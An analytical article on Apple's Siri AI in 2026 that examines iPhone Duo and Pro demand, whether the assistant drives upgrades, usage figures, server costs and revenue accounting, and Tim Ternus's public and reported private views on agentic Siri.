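A three-month wait shows more people want the Duo than Apple can supply, but it doesn't show how many. Foldables account for less than 5 percent of the smartphone market, so a modest number of buyers could exhaust a small supply. Apple also warned in July of severe supply constraints on iPhones and Macs, according to Fortune (2026), so sales may understate demand for the Pro models too.

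Price increases, by contrast, can make demand look stronger than it is. If Apple sells as many of the smaller Pro as last year, its revenue from that phone rises by about 9 percent because each one costs $100 more. Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) makes the general point that nobody outside Apple can tell how much of its growth came from higher prices.

### Are people upgrading for the AI?

The iPhone was selling very well before Siri AI arrived. In the December 2025 quarter, nearly nine months before Siri AI's release, iPhone revenue grew 23.3 percent, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). Six Colors reported that the iPhone 17 generation had four consecutive quarters of roughly 20 percent growth. Growth in the quarter when Siri AI came out was the same or a little lower.

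Apple's finance chief also said it was the best iPhone year in every region, including Greater China. Apple Intelligence was not available in mainland China at any point that year, so AI can't have been necessary for iPhone sales there.

Siri AI is also a free update for many recent iPhones, so it mainly gives owners of older ones a reason to upgrade. People who order a Duo pay at least $1,999, mostly for a larger screen, since a much cheaper iPhone runs the same assistant.

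Apple could test whether Siri AI drives upgrades by comparing iPhone 15 owners with iPhone 15 Pro owners. Both phones came out on the same day in 2023, but only the Pro can run Siri AI. If the assistant drives upgrades, the rate at which iPhone 15 owners replace their phones should have risen more after September 14 than the rate for Pro owners. The test compares changes in these rates because Pro owners may upgrade more often anyway.

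Outsiders could compare iPhone sales in France, where iPhones don't have Siri AI, with sales in the UK, where they do. They would need estimates for each country, because Apple's published figure for Europe combines the two. The December quarter will be more informative than the September one, but its sales will also reflect the Duo, higher prices and holiday shopping, so a record quarter would not by itself show that people wanted Siri AI.

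### How many people use Siri AI?

On the November 2 earnings call, Apple did not disclose how many people use Siri AI, what share of devices run it or how often people use the features that need a server, according to Rijo. Ternus said Apple was "very pleased with the reviews and feedback" and that more and more people were trying it.

He repeated that Siri gets more than 2.5 billion requests a day. Spread over more than 2.5 billion active devices, that is about one request per device per day, though some devices are probably used for dozens and many for none. The figure covers every version of Siri, including the old one on phones that can't run Siri AI.

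The figure also doesn't show any growth. Apple used the same number in the keynote on September 9, before the new assistant came out, and AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) describes it as one Apple "revisited" in November. Use may have risen since September without Apple updating the figure, or people may be asking Siri for the same timers and songs as before.

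To show that Siri AI is becoming a habit, Apple could publish the share of eligible owners who use it every week and how many still do after three months. It could also publish how many requests use personal context, which is supposed to set the iPhone apart. Muse's 10 million accounts are a weak measure of lasting use, but Apple has not published even a comparable figure for Siri AI.

### What the servers cost

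Apple expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, to fall from 47.9 percent to between 45 and 46 percent in the December quarter. The main reason is the price of memory chips, but Apple also cited the cost of expanding Siri AI, according to Herrera. Apple's shares fell in after-hours trading because of the forecast.

Apple's mention of server costs to investors is evidence about how much work the phone does locally. Requests that stay on the phone don't add to those costs, so enough other requests must be going to servers for Apple to mention them. Apple did not give the amount, and some of the spending may be preparation for future users.

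Apple treats Siri AI as part of what people buy with the device, so it will record a portion of the revenue from each sale over the device's lifetime, as it already does for Maps and iCloud. For example, if Apple valued three years of Siri AI at $30 of a phone's price, it would record $10 a year instead of all $30 on the day of the sale. Siri AI's server costs count against Apple's Services business, which includes iCloud and the App Store.

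Services revenue grew almost 10 percent in the September quarter, the slowest rate in three years, and Apple forecast slower growth for the holidays. Offering higher Siri AI limits to iCloud+ subscribers is one way Apple could increase that growth. Six Colors wrote that iCloud+ is slowly changing from a storage plan into a broader membership, and that analysts were probably happy to hear of a plan to make money from AI.

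This gives Apple a reason to want heavy use of Siri AI, but only if enough heavy users pay. A rival that sells a $20 subscription has a similar problem, but without the profit from a $1,199 phone.

Apple is spending more on development too. Its operating expenses for the December quarter should be 11 to 13 percent higher than a year earlier, and its finance chief attributed the increase to research and development, "in particular AI", according to Rijo.

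### What Ternus has said since the keynote

An analyst on the November call asked Ternus about the shift toward agents such as Muse. He acknowledged that Siri AI is "primarily request-based today" but said its architecture, built around the System Orchestrator, gives Apple room to expand what the assistant can do. He called agents "promising tools for users" and stressed that people must understand what access they are granting. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) took this to mean that Apple wants to add agent features, but only once it is sure users understand the risks.

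Six days later, Bloomberg reported that Ternus was less patient in private. He had recently met software chief Craig Federighi and told him that Apple needed to speed up its software plans and quickly go beyond obligatory improvements to Siri, according to Rechsteiner. Ternus was reportedly frustrated that Apple treated AI less urgently than its competitors did.

Bloomberg described Federighi as an AI skeptic who worries about privacy, security and the technology's effects on society. It also reported that he prefers to plan 12 to 18 months ahead, while Apple's hardware teams plan several years ahead, according to 虎嗅网. The mismatch has sometimes delayed products or led to unpolished first versions. This matters for the hub idea because Apple has to choose a phone's chip and memory long before it knows which AI models the phone will run.

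The public and private accounts are compatible. Ternus could believe that agents need strong safeguards and also think Apple is taking too long to build them. But the private account comes from a single Bloomberg newsletter, and the articles that repeat it don't independently confirm it.

According to the same report, Apple plans to turn Siri into an assistant that can handle tasks without constant instructions (Quintet, 2026, *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress*). The new version could arrive as early as 2027 (Chawake, 2026, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*). Apple has not announced a date, and customers waited 27 months the last time it promised a much more capable Siri.
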